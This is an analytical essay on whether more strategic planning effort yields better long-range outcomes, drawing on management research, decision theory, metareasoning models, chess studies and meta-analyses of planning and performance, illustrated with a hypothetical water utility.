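# Does more planning effort produce better long-range strategic outcomes?

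## What planning effort is and how its results can be judged

Strategic planning is the work an organisation does to decide where it will put its money, people and attention over the coming years. Large firms took it up in the 1960s, and it spread quickly through public bodies from the 1980s. *Strategic Planning Research* (Wolf and Floyd, 2013), a review of three decades of studies, defines it as a recurring, more or less formal process that gives structure to making, carrying out and checking strategy. Scenarios, war games and forecasts serve much the same purpose. Organisations pay for all of these because they expect more thought beforehand to bring better results.

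For example, the board of a regional water utility might have to decide, a year from now, whether to build a reservoir that would take ten years to construct and then serve the region for fifty. The utility's strategy team must choose between planning for six months and planning for one, which would leave five months for drilling test sites, talking to landowners and repairing leaks.

Planning effort is the time, people and money the team spends deciding what to do before it acts. Plan quality is how well the team does that work, meaning whether it looks at the right options, checks its figures and notices what could go wrong. Effort and quality can easily differ, since six months of meetings can produce a worse plan than four good weeks. A strategic outcome is the eventual result in the area the plan was meant to affect, which here means how much water people have, what they pay for it and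 how often the taps run dry.

The planning horizon is how far into the future the plan reaches, about sixty years for the reservoir. Igor Ansoff, whose book *Corporate Strategy* (1965) did much to make planning popular among firms, defined it more strictly as the period over which a firm can forecast to within about 20 per cent. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (1994), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg called this extraordinary, because to know that period in advance a firm would first have to predict its own ability to predict. He also cited a review in which Spyros Makridakis and Robin Hogarth judged forecasts of two years or longer to be notoriously inaccurate. On Ansoff's definition, then, the utility's horizon might end before construction starts. The looser definition avoids Mintzberg's objection, but it allows a plan's horizon to extend much further than anyone can forecast.

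### Planning at all, planning more, planning differently

If the eventual result could be scored on a single scale, V(e, m) would be the average score when a team plans for e months using method m. The effect of planning at all is the difference between V(1, m) and the average score with no planning. The marginal return to planning is the score added by one more month, which averages (V(6, m) − V(1, m)) / 5 between months one and six. The effect of method is the difference between V(6, a) and V(6, b), where two teams each plan for six months, one using method a and the other method b.

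The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a utility scores 100 with no planning, 130 after one month and 132 after six. A researcher who compares utilities that plan with utilities that do not will find a gain of about 30 points, and may well recommend more planning. But the last five months added only 2 points. If each month of delay also lowers the score by 1 point, because leaks get worse and land gets more expensive, the longer plan leaves the utility 3 points worse off than the short one. Formal models of when to stop planning weigh this loss from delay against the marginal return. If a team that spent its six months testing the reservoir against several contrasting futures would have scored 145, the choice of method matters far more than the choice between one month and six.

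Much of the research cannot separate these effects because of how it measures planning. Amoo, Lodorfos and Mahtab (2022), in *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research*, criticise many studies for sorting organisations into just two or three classes of planner. Comparing planners with non-planners can help show whether planning helps at all, but not how much a sixth month of planning adds, however large the sample.

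Finer measures mostly describe how an organisation plans. George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, distinguish three. Planning is formal to the extent that an organisation follows a systematic procedure, analyses itself and its surroundings, and writes down goals and plans. It is comprehensive if the organisation examines many options before choosing, and participatory if people beyond the top managers take part. An organisation could score high on all three after planning for a few weeks or for a year. To answer the utility's question, a trial would need to compare a group that plans for one month with a group that plans for six, both using the same method. A trial of different methods would need groups that work the same hours.

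### What people felt, believed and decided, and what happened

Suppose the team takes its six months. In a questionnaire at the end, most members rate the exercise as very useful, which is a result about what they felt. Their estimate of the chance of a severe drought within twenty years has risen from 10 to 30 per cent, which is a result about what they believed. The board then drops the large reservoir in favour of a smaller one and a pipeline to a neighbouring region, so the planning has also changed what the organisation decided. Of the results in this example, only the number of days of rationing and the level of water bills over the next twenty years measure what happened to the region.

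A change at one of these levels does not necessarily lead to a change at the next. The team could enjoy the workshops and leave with the same estimates it brought. It could revise its estimates, and the board could still vote as it would have anyway. The board could choose the pipeline and then fail to get it built. A change is also not always an improvement, because the revised estimate of 30 per cent may be further from the true risk than the original 10 per cent.

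Wolf and Floyd similarly distinguish proximate outcomes of planning, such as better decisions, coordination and shared understanding, from distal ones, such as the organisation's performance. Early research looked directly at distal outcomes, usually profits. Amoo and colleagues object that this skips implementation, since even a sophisticated plan changes nothing until someone acts on it. If a study finds no link between plans and profits, the plans may have been bad, or they may have been good but never carried out.

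Satisfaction is much easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to results. Wolf and Floyd cite a large survey in which only 11 per cent of managers said they were satisfied with the results of strategic planning. Amoo and colleagues cite surveys by the consulting firm Bain & Company in which satisfaction stayed very high. The surveys may have used different questions and covered different groups of people. Even if their findings agreed, they would measure only how managers felt about planning.

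### Why long-range results are hard to score

Judging planning by outcomes rather than questionnaires requires many decisions, because luck strongly affects each one. A utility makes a decision of this size perhaps once in a generation. If good planning raised the chance that a major decision turns out well from 50 to 60 per cent, which would be a substantial effect, a well-planned decision would turn out better than a poorly planned one 30 per cent of the time and worse 20 per cent of the time. In the remaining half of cases, both would succeed or both would fail. A researcher would need nearly 400 independent decisions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

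Even some advocates of planning have expected effects not much larger than this. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror wanted governments to do far more explicit long-range strategy, yet he wrote in *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking* (1968) that an overall improvement of "ten per cent" would be a tremendous achievement. He meant the figure loosely, but a handful of cases cannot show a gain of about that size.

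The results of long-range planning also take a long time to appear. Mintzberg's *Tracking Strategies* traced the strategies that organisations had actually followed, over three or four decades in most cases and a century and a half in one. Over such a long period, managers and markets change and other plans replace the original one, so even a clear success is hard to credit to six months of planning at the start.

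Reviewers also cannot see what would have happened if the region with the pipeline had planned for one month and built the reservoir instead. They can compare it with other regions, but those had different rainfall, politics and boards. Researchers therefore cannot measure the effect of planning effort on a single decision. At best, they can estimate its average effect across many.

Some good plans also prevent the events that would have shown their value. If the team foresees a drought and the board builds the pipeline in time, the region never rations water, and a reviewer twenty years later may conclude that the team worried about nothing. This problem matters a good deal for Dror's conception of planning, because he thought merely avoiding some of the worst available choices would be a great achievement.

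For these reasons, most studies use substitutes, such as forecasts that resolve within months, expert grades of decisions, or profits after a year or two. These measures are reasonable, but each needs a separate argument that it tracks results decades later.

### Three ways a comparison can mislead

Even if a study of hundreds of organisations finds that those that plan more also perform better, planning may account for little of the correlation.

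A selection effect arises when the organisations that plan more already differed from the rest. George and colleagues observe that bigger organisations may have more resources to put into formal and comprehensive planning. Bigger organisations may also borrow more cheaply and hire better engineers. If those advantages produce the good results, planning will accompany success without causing it. Researchers can adjust for size, which is easy to measure, but will find it harder to adjust for the competence of the managers, who may do everything carefully, including planning.

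Reverse causation occurs when an organization's results affect how much it plans. A utility with a healthy surplus can afford a strategy department, and one in a cash crisis tends to close it. A survey of both utilities in the same year will find planning and prosperity together. Measuring planning first and performance later helps somewhat, but success tends to persist, so last year's surplus may explain both this year's planning and next year's surplus. Random assignment addresses both selection and reverse causation because chance decides who plans.

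Common-source bias can arise when the same person rates both an organisation's planning and its performance. A manager who is in a cheerful mood, or proud of the organisation, will tend to rate both highly. Across hundreds of managers, this inflates the correlation and could even create one where none exists. Researchers can avoid the problem by taking performance from another source, such as audited accounts. Of the 31 articles that George and colleagues analysed, 24 drew on single-source data, and the correlations were significantly smaller in work that used several sources. Separate sources do not correct for selection, however, because a firm that was already rich will also look rich in its accounts.

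### The planning school and its critics

The debate over planning is older than most of this evidence. One side is what scholars call the synoptic tradition, named for the idea of seeing the whole at once. Planners in this tradition set out goals, survey the options, work out their consequences and choose the best. In 1964 Ansoff described the procedure as a series of steps for closing a gap. The firm sets objectives, measures how far it is from them and searches for a strategy that would reduce the distance. It accepts a strategy that nearly closes the gap. If a strategy closes only part of the gap, the firm keeps it provisionally and looks for another to add. If it does little, the firm rejects it and searches again. The case for this method is sensible enough, since analysis should work better than gut feeling and clear goals stop people from working toward different ends. On this view,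 more effort allows a wider search and better tests.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that anyone could carry out synoptic, or comprehensive, planning. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagined an official responsible for controlling inflation. A synoptic official would have to rank every value at stake, from full employment to the safety of small savings, decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and then compare all possible policies, including abolishing prices and markets. The practical alternative is to aim at something simple, such as level prices, keep a few other goals in view, compare a few policies close to the present one, and expect to return to the problem. Lindblom based his case on the limits of individual minds and on people's disagreements about what they want. Foresight is also worth less when steps are small and officials can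 correct mistakes in the next attempt.

Dror replied to Lindblom in 1964, in an essay that Aguilar Villanueva (1992) reprinted in *La hechura de las políticas*, a Spanish-language anthology. He thought Lindblom's argument had merits but gave officials an excuse for inertia, and he didn't accept that they had to choose between exhaustive analysis and muddling. In his own model, officials first estimate roughly what the options might yield. They then take small steps if they prefer to run little risk, or investigate further if they prefer to innovate. They also decide deliberately whether the problem is important enough to deserve fuller analysis. Dror listed more inputs, "especially time", among the ways to improve the rational part of the work, but he also gave intuition and invention a place. In a 1968 paper, he added that small reforms may achieve nothing, because the rest of the system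 adjusts around them and turns a new planning method into "an empty ritual". If so, planning effort could bring almost no benefit until it passes some threshold.

In a 1967 essay in the same anthology, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that some steps are large. United States defence spending rose from 5 per cent of national output in 1950 to 10.3 per cent in 1951, with the Korean War, then stayed between 9 and 11.3 per cent from 1954 to 1960. The yearly adjustments, which looked like muddling through, were made within one large decision. Building a reservoir is also a large decision, so Lindblom's advice fits it less well than it fits a yearly budget.

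In *Patterns in Strategy Formation*, Mintzberg (1978) defined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", which let him study the strategies organisations had followed as well as the ones they had intended. An emergent strategy is a pattern that forms through successive responses to events, without being set out in advance. By 1994 he had concluded that formal planning wrongly assumes that planners can predict breaks in a trend, that strategists can stand apart from daily operations, and that a procedure can produce a strategy. He also thought that plans make organisations rigid, so more planning could do harm.

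Mintzberg was criticising formalised procedure, which is how he defined planning. He did not object in principle to managers going to a mountain retreat to talk about strategy. His criticism would largely not apply to six months of loosely organised thinking, though that still counts as planning effort. He also did not think that organisations should simply improvise. In a 1987 article, which he quotes in *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, he wrote that purely deliberate strategy rules out learning, while purely emergent strategy rules out control.

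In *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's 'The design school'*, Ansoff (1991) answered an earlier version of this attack on planning. He argued that its method was deficient and that its claims did not match what firms visibly did. He knew the opposing case, since the economist John Kay recalls finding Lindblom's article in a reader on business strategy that Ansoff had edited. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that the evidence for Lindblom's critique of synoptic planning has grown stronger since 1959. Lindblom's full method has almost disappeared, but parts of it, such as searching near the present position and adapting by repeated trial, thrive in computer science and operations research, often alongside the optimising calculations of the synoptic school.

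For the water utility, the dispute is about the shape of V. Ansoff's procedure gives reason to expect the score to keep rising with each month of search and testing. Lindblom's argument suggests that the score flattens early, once the team has compared the few options it can understand. Mintzberg's suggests that it may fall if the extra months go into a formal plan that the utility is then unwilling to change. A comparison of planners with non-planners could give the same result under all three views.

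## What decision theory predicts about the return to more planning

The best argument that extra planning can't hurt is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. It shows that a rational decision maker who can get free information should expect to do at least as well by getting it before choosing as by choosing straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

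Suppose the water utility's board puts the chance that demand will grow at 60 per cent. A reservoir scores 100 if demand grows and −80 if it doesn't, because customers would then spend decades paying for water they don't need. A pipeline scores 20 either way. If the board has to choose today, it should build the reservoir, which scores 28 on average. A free study that predicted demand correctly 80 per cent of the time would raise the average to about 50, because the board would build the reservoir if the study predicted growth and the pipeline if it didn't. A study that was right only 52 per cent of the time would leave the average at 28, because the board would build the reservoir whatever the study predicted.

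Good's proof generalises this. Let f(j, k) be the score of option j if the study produces finding k, multiplied by the probability of that finding. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left-hand side is the score of a board that picks the best option for each finding, and the right-hand side is the score of a board that must pick one option to cover every possible finding. The first board can still pick the same option every time, so it can't expect to do worse than the second. It expects to do strictly better unless one option is best for every finding.

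### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

Ahmed and Salow spell out the proof's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. "Free" has to mean that getting the information uses up nothing, including time and other opportunities. The decision maker must choose the option with the highest expected value, revise beliefs by the rules of probability, and know beforehand that they will do both. Getting the information must also not affect anything the options' success depends on.

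Real planners break all of these conditions. Planning takes time, and planners misread what they find. Ahmed and Salow cite work by John Geanakoplos showing that wishful thinking, forgetfulness, stubbornness or taking a signal at face value can each make the theorem fail. If the board took the 52 per cent study at face value and built whatever it pointed to, its average score would be about 26, compared with 28 if it had not read the study.

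Other people may also react to the planning. If landowners heard about the demand study and raised their prices enough to cut the reservoir's value by 45 points, even the 80 per cent study would leave the board with about 25 points, less than it would get by choosing at once. This is a serious problem in business and war, where rivals watch for signs of what an organisation intends.

Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even for a careful reasoner with no rivals. They imagine an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions, and an observer who can read it only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The observer would lose in the same way at every position, and one who knows this in advance should refuse to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the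 example depends on a disputed account of what counts as evidence. The traditional reply, which Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, is that learning has some hidden drawback in apparent exceptions to the theorem. For a planning team, the most important drawback is usually an obvious one, the time that planning takes.

### When to stop planning

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a rule for when a machine should stop computing and act, a problem in metareasoning (reasoning about how to reason). *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the value of a computation is the improvement it should bring to the eventual decision, minus its cost. The machine keeps computing until no computation has positive value. By this rule, the utility should plan for another month only if it expects the improvement in its decision to be worth more than a month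 of leaks and rising land prices. Another month has no value if it only makes the board more confident in a choice it would have made anyway.

The rule covers the computations that may follow as well as the next one. A month of surveying might change nothing by itself but make a second month decisive, so a board that judged each month separately would stop too early. This matters if Dror was right that effort may achieve almost nothing until it passes a threshold.

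Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, turned this kind of rule into a formula. They had in mind a doctor who can refine a diagnosis while the patient gets worse. In their simplest model the answer improves quickly at first and then levels off, while delay costs the same amount every moment. For a team that plans for t months, the net gain is

N(t) = G(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − ct.

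G is the most that planning could add to the result. The time constant τ sets the speed, since planning delivers about 63 per cent of G in the first τ months. The cost of delay is c per month. At time t, a little more planning adds value at the rate (G/τ)e^(−t/τ) per month, and the team should stop when this rate has fallen to c. Solving for t gives

t* = τ ln(G/(cτ)).

If cτ is at least G, the best t is zero, because planning costs more than it brings from the very start.

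If G = 100, τ = 2 and c = 5, the best planning time is about 4.6 months and the net gain is about 67. If delay raises c to 25, the best planning time falls to about 1.4 months and the net gain to about 15.

| Months of planning | Gain before the cost of delay | Net gain if delay costs 5 a month | Net gain if delay costs 25 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 34 | 14 |
| 2 | 63 | 53 | 13 |
| 4 | 86 | 66 | −14 |
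| 6 | 95 | 65 | −55 |
| 12 | 100 | 40 | −200 |

When the penalty for delay is small, the top of the curve is fairly flat. A team that plans for four or six months ends up within about 2 points of the best result, so it doesn't need to know G, τ and c very accurately. Planning for a year would lower its result by about 27 points. When the penalty is large, six months of planning is much worse than none. The best planning time can also change a lot. In one of Horvitz and Breese's examples, doubling the penalty for delay cut the best thinking time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23, and the net value from 0.23 to 0.02 on a scale where a complete answer is worth 1.

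A better method can reduce τ in the model. If τ falls from two months to one and the delay penalty stays at 5, the best planning time drops to 3 months and the net gain rises to 80. AI that speeds up analysis would have the same effect. Teams with good methods may therefore plan for less time and get better results. A researcher surveying teams could then find that shorter planning is correlated with success, even though each team would do worse if it cut its own planning short.

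The smooth curve assumes that the gain from planning levels off steadily. Horvitz and Breese point out that if it doesn't, there may be several peaks to compare. The model also leaves out Mintzberg's worry that a formal plan makes an organisation rigid, in which case the gain itself would eventually fall. Researchers have reported an inverted U for planning effort in projects, which would fit either the model or Mintzberg's explanation.

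Deciding when to stop planning also takes effort. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, because a good reasoner would reach the same solution without it and with less effort, but that a moderate amount can do better than either. The utility would probably need only a rough estimate of what each month of delay costs.

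### Errors over a long horizon

The model takes G as given, but G depends partly on how far ahead the plan has to work. Suppose each step of a plan is right with probability 0.95, the steps are independent, and the plan succeeds only if all of them are right. A ten-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.60, and a twenty-step plan with probability 0.36. A plan with one step for each of the reservoir's sixty years succeeds with probability of about 0.05. More careful work helps by lowering the error rate. Halving it raises the twenty-step probability to 0.60, so the team can plan about twice as far with the same reliability. Each further doubling requires halving the error rate again.

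Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that looking further ahead and thinking harder about later steps can make decisions worse, even with unlimited computing power. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten possible situations and two actions. A program estimated the rules of each problem from a small amount of data, then worked out the best course of action as if its estimates were correct. The researchers scored the result under the true rules, over a horizon of roughly 100 steps. With between 5 and 50 short records of experience, the program did best on average when it planned as if only the next two or three steps mattered. The best planning horizon got longer as the data increased.

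The reason is overfitting, or mistaking noise in the data for a real pattern. A program that plans only for the immediate reward will choose the same actions whatever its estimates of the future. As its horizon grows, more courses of action could come out best, depending on the estimated rules. Problems of this size have 1,024 possible courses of action, and at long horizons at least 256 of them could look optimal. A program with little data is then likely to pick one that looks best because of errors in its estimates. Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss, which has two parts. The part from ignoring later consequences shrinks as the horizon lengthens, and the part from using an inaccurate model grows. More data reduces the second part, so looking further ahead becomes more worthwhile as knowledge improves.

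They found the same pattern in a standard test problem where the program had an accurate model but could sample only some of the possible futures. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. This suggests that a planning team should improve its understanding of the next few years before extending the plan by another few decades.

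The result counts against tailoring a reservoir to a detailed forecast of water demand in 2070 when the data behind that forecast are thin. It doesn't show that a water board should ignore 2070. In the random problems, each action could lead to any of five of the ten situations, so a bad choice seldom had lasting effects, whereas a reservoir built in the wrong valley stays there.

The calculation with 0.95 is also a simplification because better short-range forecasts need not produce better long-range plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a world model, an AI model that predicts how its surroundings will change. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at reaching a distant goal. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, so comparing only three can't show why this happened.

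### Replanning and keeping options open

The calculation also left out corrections made along the way. If the team checks each step and repairs four errors out of five before they do damage, only 1 step in 100 fails permanently, and a twenty-step plan succeeds with probability 0.82 instead of 0.36. Lindblom's case for small steps relied on such corrections.

AI planners that control simulated machines work in much this way. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one that plans a short series of actions but replans from the real situation at every step, so it never needs accurate predictions far ahead. Across four tasks, it did best when it planned between 6 and 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were 9 to 86 per cent lower than at its usual setting of 6, and planning took more than three times as much computation.

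How far ahead a planner needs to look depends on how long its decision commits it. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on energy storage, separates the period an operator commits to now from the longer period it considers when deciding. The longer period is long enough when no price after its end could change what the operator should do now. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines a similar limit, beyond which even perfect information about the future adds no profit. A battery can charge and discharge many times before next year, so its operator can ignore next year's prices when setting tomorrow's schedule. The water board can't ignore distant years in this way, because building the reservoir commits it for about sixty years at once.

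The board may be able to delay its choice, though. In the earlier example, suppose it can reserve the site and wait five years to see whether demand grows. Reserving the site takes 5 points off either outcome, and waiting takes another 20 off the value of the reservoir but nothing off the pipeline. The board would then average 51 points, against 28 if it had to choose today. A perfect forecast of demand, available today, would raise the average to 68. That is a gain of 40 points for a board that must choose now, but only 17 for one that can reserve the site. Being able to wait therefore lowers the return to further forecasting. Waiting isn't always better, however. If it took 60 points off the reservoir, the board would do slightly better to build at once. The board also has to spend some time planning to discover that it can reserve the site.

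Planning effort should therefore go mainly to decisions that are hard to reverse. A board that can easily reverse a decision next year has much less reason to spend six months making it.

### The optimiser's curse

Planners in the synoptic tradition take the option with the highest estimated value. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that someone who does this should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. They called this effect the optimiser's curse. It occurs because the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

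The overestimate grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve. The estimate for the best-looking of three options exceeds that option's true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options the average excess is 1.54, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for thirty. So if estimates are typically off by £10 million, the best-looking of ten equally good projects will, on average, seem about £15 million better than it is.

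The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, though not as weak as Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to* the original article (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised the figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed, and the planner picks the right option 73 per cent of the time.

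*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, points out that a person can make the best decision available and still be too optimistic about what it will bring. If the utility must build one of ten equally well-studied schemes, picking the one with the highest estimate is sensible. The inflated estimate does harm when the board uses it to decide whether to build anything at all, or when the board knows much more about some schemes than about others.

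The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, and to shrink noisier estimates more. *SAGE* (2026) calculates the adjusted estimate with a standard formula, μ + b(x − μ), where x is the original estimate, μ is the average for options of this kind, and b is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Suppose schemes of this kind average 50 points and their true values have a standard deviation of 10. The team has studied one scheme briefly and estimates it at 72, with a typical error of 10. Its b is 0.5, so its adjusted estimate is 61. The team has studied another scheme more closely and estimates it at 66, with a typical error of 5. Its b is 0.8, so its adjusted estimate is about 63. The board should therefore choose the second scheme, although its original estimate was lower.

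Choosing by the adjusted estimates removes the curse if μ and the two variances are correct, but Ben-Haim asks where a planner would get these values. A company that has tested hundreds of small product changes can calculate them from its records, but a utility that builds one reservoir in a generation has to guess, perhaps from other utilities' projects. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the planner wants to choose the best option or accurately estimate the value of the chosen one.

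Shrinking estimates deals with random errors, but a wide search can do more damage if the measure itself is wrong. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites research on picking the best of many candidates by an imperfect score. As the number of candidates grew, the winner's score kept rising, but its true quality peaked and then fell. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to owe its score to flaws in the measure. A planning team can therefore gain less from time spent listing more options than from time spent checking the few that look best.

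### Thinking time in chess

Chess makes it unusually easy to measure how much extra thinking helps, because players have numerical ratings and there are thousands of games to compare. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three-quarters of the game points when they play each other.

In *Computer Chess Strength* (1982), Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other while searching to different depths. Searching one move deeper, counting each side's move separately, added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at the greatest depths. It also multiplied the number of positions to examine several times over. Steady gains in strength therefore required repeatedly multiplying the machine's thinking time, so an extra minute improved a long search much less than a short one.

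People also play chess better with more time, but they show much of their skill even when they have little. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) studied games in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents simultaneously, with far less time for each move. His results corresponded to a rating only about 100 points below his usual one. Bruce Burns, in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), found that results in games played with less than 5 per cent of the normal time accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings. That figure reflects how players compare with one another, so they may all still play worse when rushed. Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) examined the moves themselves and found that both experts and weaker players chose better ones after extra deliberation, on both easy and hard problems.

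Chess suits planning about as well as any activity could. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Players also replan after every move and find out within hours whether they were right, so they can learn from thousands of games. A water board has none of these advantages, and errors in its forecasts would limit what it gains from looking further ahead. It might still gain more from its first month of planning than a grandmaster does from an extra hour, because it may start much further from the best available choice.

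## Surveys of firms, public bodies and projects

Strategists aren't rated the way chess players are, so researchers have mostly relied on surveys. Researchers score how an organisation plans and how well it performs, then calculate the correlation between the two scores. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the scores have no linear relationship. Individual surveys have produced conflicting results for decades, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies.

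### Three decades of averages

Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. Some of the original studies had found clear benefits, others no effect, and a few small negative effects. Boyd thought the true relationship was stronger than it looked because the studies measured planning badly, and random measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero. If 30 per cent of the variation in each score is error, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as 0.21.

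Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994), in a reply also called *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, showed that the way planning is measured can change the result. Their interviewers had visited 113 large American manufacturers and collected over 500 items about how each one planned. They also asked a simple question, similar to those in earlier surveys, about whether the company regularly produced a formal corporate plan. The 70 firms that answered yes earned no better return on capital than the 43 that answered no, and several of the 70 turned out to do no corporate planning. Differences appeared only when the researchers sorted firms by what their plans contained.

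| Type of planning | Firms | Return on capital, 1977–81 (%) | Still independent in 1991 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, company-wide | 24 | 12.0 | 67 |
| Strategic, in divisions only | 37 | 11.2 | 70 |
| Mainly financial, company-wide | 34 | 10.5 | 39 |
| Mainly financial, in divisions only | 11 | 9.2 | 55 |
| No longer-term plans | 7 | 13.2 | 29 |

The seven firms without plans had the highest average return because one of them was very profitable. Without it, their average was 10.4 per cent. The last column is more interesting because few studies of planning follow firms for so long. About 69 per cent of the firms with strategic plans were still independent in 1991, compared with 42 per cent of those whose plans were mostly budgets. Capon and colleagues say strategic planning doubled a firm's chance of survival, which slightly overstates the difference. They also count a firm as lost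 if another company bought it, even at a good price for its shareholders. Adjusting for size, industry, diversification and the maturity of the firm's products made almost no difference, but they could not adjust for how good the managers were.

Miller and Cardinal (1994), in *Strategic Planning and Firm Performance*, pooled 26 studies and concluded that planning improves performance. They attributed most of the conflicting results to differences in research methods and found that firms' circumstances mattered little. Wolf and Floyd think this conclusion, along with Mintzberg's attack on planning, reduced researchers' interest in the subject. The leading academic journals they reviewed published about four articles a year on planning until 1994 and only one or two a year afterwards.

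In the largest of these syntheses, *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2023) used 183 samples, 84 of which no earlier meta-analysis had included. They corrected for measurement error, as Boyd's argument would require, and for the information lost when researchers split a continuous scale into "planners" and "non-planners". (A split at the midpoint typically lowers a correlation by about a fifth.) Planning was still associated with better performance. The relationship was stable over time and across types of planning, and stronger in manufacturing and in larger firms, but its size depended on how researchers had measured planning and performance.

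Organisations that plan almost certainly tend to do somewhat better, but it is much less clear how much better they do and whether planning is the reason.

### What a correlation of 0.23 means

George and colleagues included public bodies as well as firms. They took 87 correlations between planning and performance from 31 studies, and the average was 0.229, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.186 to 0.271. Squaring that average shows that about 5 per cent of the variation in performance is associated with variation in planning. If both scores follow a bell curve, an organisation in the top half for planning has a 57 per cent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 43 per cent for one in the bottom half. Most boards would pay for that improvement if they knew that planning caused it, but a correlation alone can't establish that.

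George and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies widely between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the correlation follows a bell curve, planning is associated with worse performance in about one setting in ten. Sector and country explain little of this variation, since the relationship was about as strong in public bodies as in firms, and about as strong outside the United States as inside. Differences in how researchers measured planning and performance explain more.

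Correlations were 0.164 lower when the data came from several sources than when one person supplied everything. They were also lower for some kinds of performance. Adding up the coefficients in George and colleagues' regression gives the correlation to expect between formal planning and performance in private American firms:

| Performance measured as | One source for everything | Several sources |
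|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (achieving goals) | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Financial results | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Efficiency | 0.06 | −0.10 |

These sums are rough. The adjustment for financial results, for example, is −0.14, with a plausible range of −0.35 to 0.07. Even so, the choice of measure can evidently turn a fairly strong relationship into a weak one. The high figure for effectiveness may also be inflated, because an organisation with a formal plan has written down its goals and may have chosen ones it knew it could reach.

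Studies of comprehensive planning, in which an organisation examines many options, found correlations only 0.011 lower than studies of formal planning, with an interval from −0.102 to 0.080. Correlations for participatory planning were 0.129 lower. These data don't really support George and colleagues' conclusion that careful consideration of many options is crucial. Organisations that do either formal or comprehensive planning thoroughly probably do both, and only six of the articles measured comprehensiveness.

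Publication bias is another worry, because George and colleagues searched only published articles, and journals may be more willing to print studies that find a benefit. If small studies are published mainly when their results are striking, they will show larger effects than big studies do. George and colleagues ran two standard tests for this pattern. Egger's test detected it clearly, with a probability below 0.001 of so strong a pattern arising by chance. Begg's test fell just short of the usual threshold, with a statistic of 1.88 against the required 1.96, but it is generally the less sensitive test. Both results therefore point towards some bias, though neither measures its size.

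A conference paper, *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), did try to estimate the size. It pooled 39 studies and found an average effect of 0.257 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.13. It then used a procedure called trim and fill to add the weak and negative results that seemed to be missing. The effect fell to 0.109, or a correlation of about 0.05, and the interval around it included zero. Trim and fill infers missing studies from a lopsided pattern in the published ones, which can have other causes. I therefore don't treat 0.05 as the true value, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on 0.23.

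### What executives expect from planning

By contrast, Mittal and Sridhar (2021), in *The Perils and Promise of Strategy Planning*, pooled 58 studies and concluded that planning, as companies now practise it, works like a placebo. Rice University's *Executives wildly overestimate financial benefits of strategy planning, research finds* reports an average correlation of 0.12 between planning and objective financial performance. Of the 717 correlations it counts, 21 per cent were significantly positive, 4 per cent significantly negative, and 75 per cent statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chapter by Mittal and Sridhar counts 758 correlations.

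The comparison is misleading, because a survey of ordinary size would usually miss a correlation of 0.12. If that were the true value everywhere and every study covered 100 firms, only about 22 per cent of the results would be significantly positive, which is almost exactly the share they counted. Under the same assumptions, chance would produce far fewer significantly negative results than the 4 per cent they counted, so planning probably does go with worse results in some firms. The two syntheses differ much more in whether they recommend planning than in their numbers. The average of 0.12 is very close to the 0.11 that George and colleagues' regression gives for financial results when the data come from several sources.

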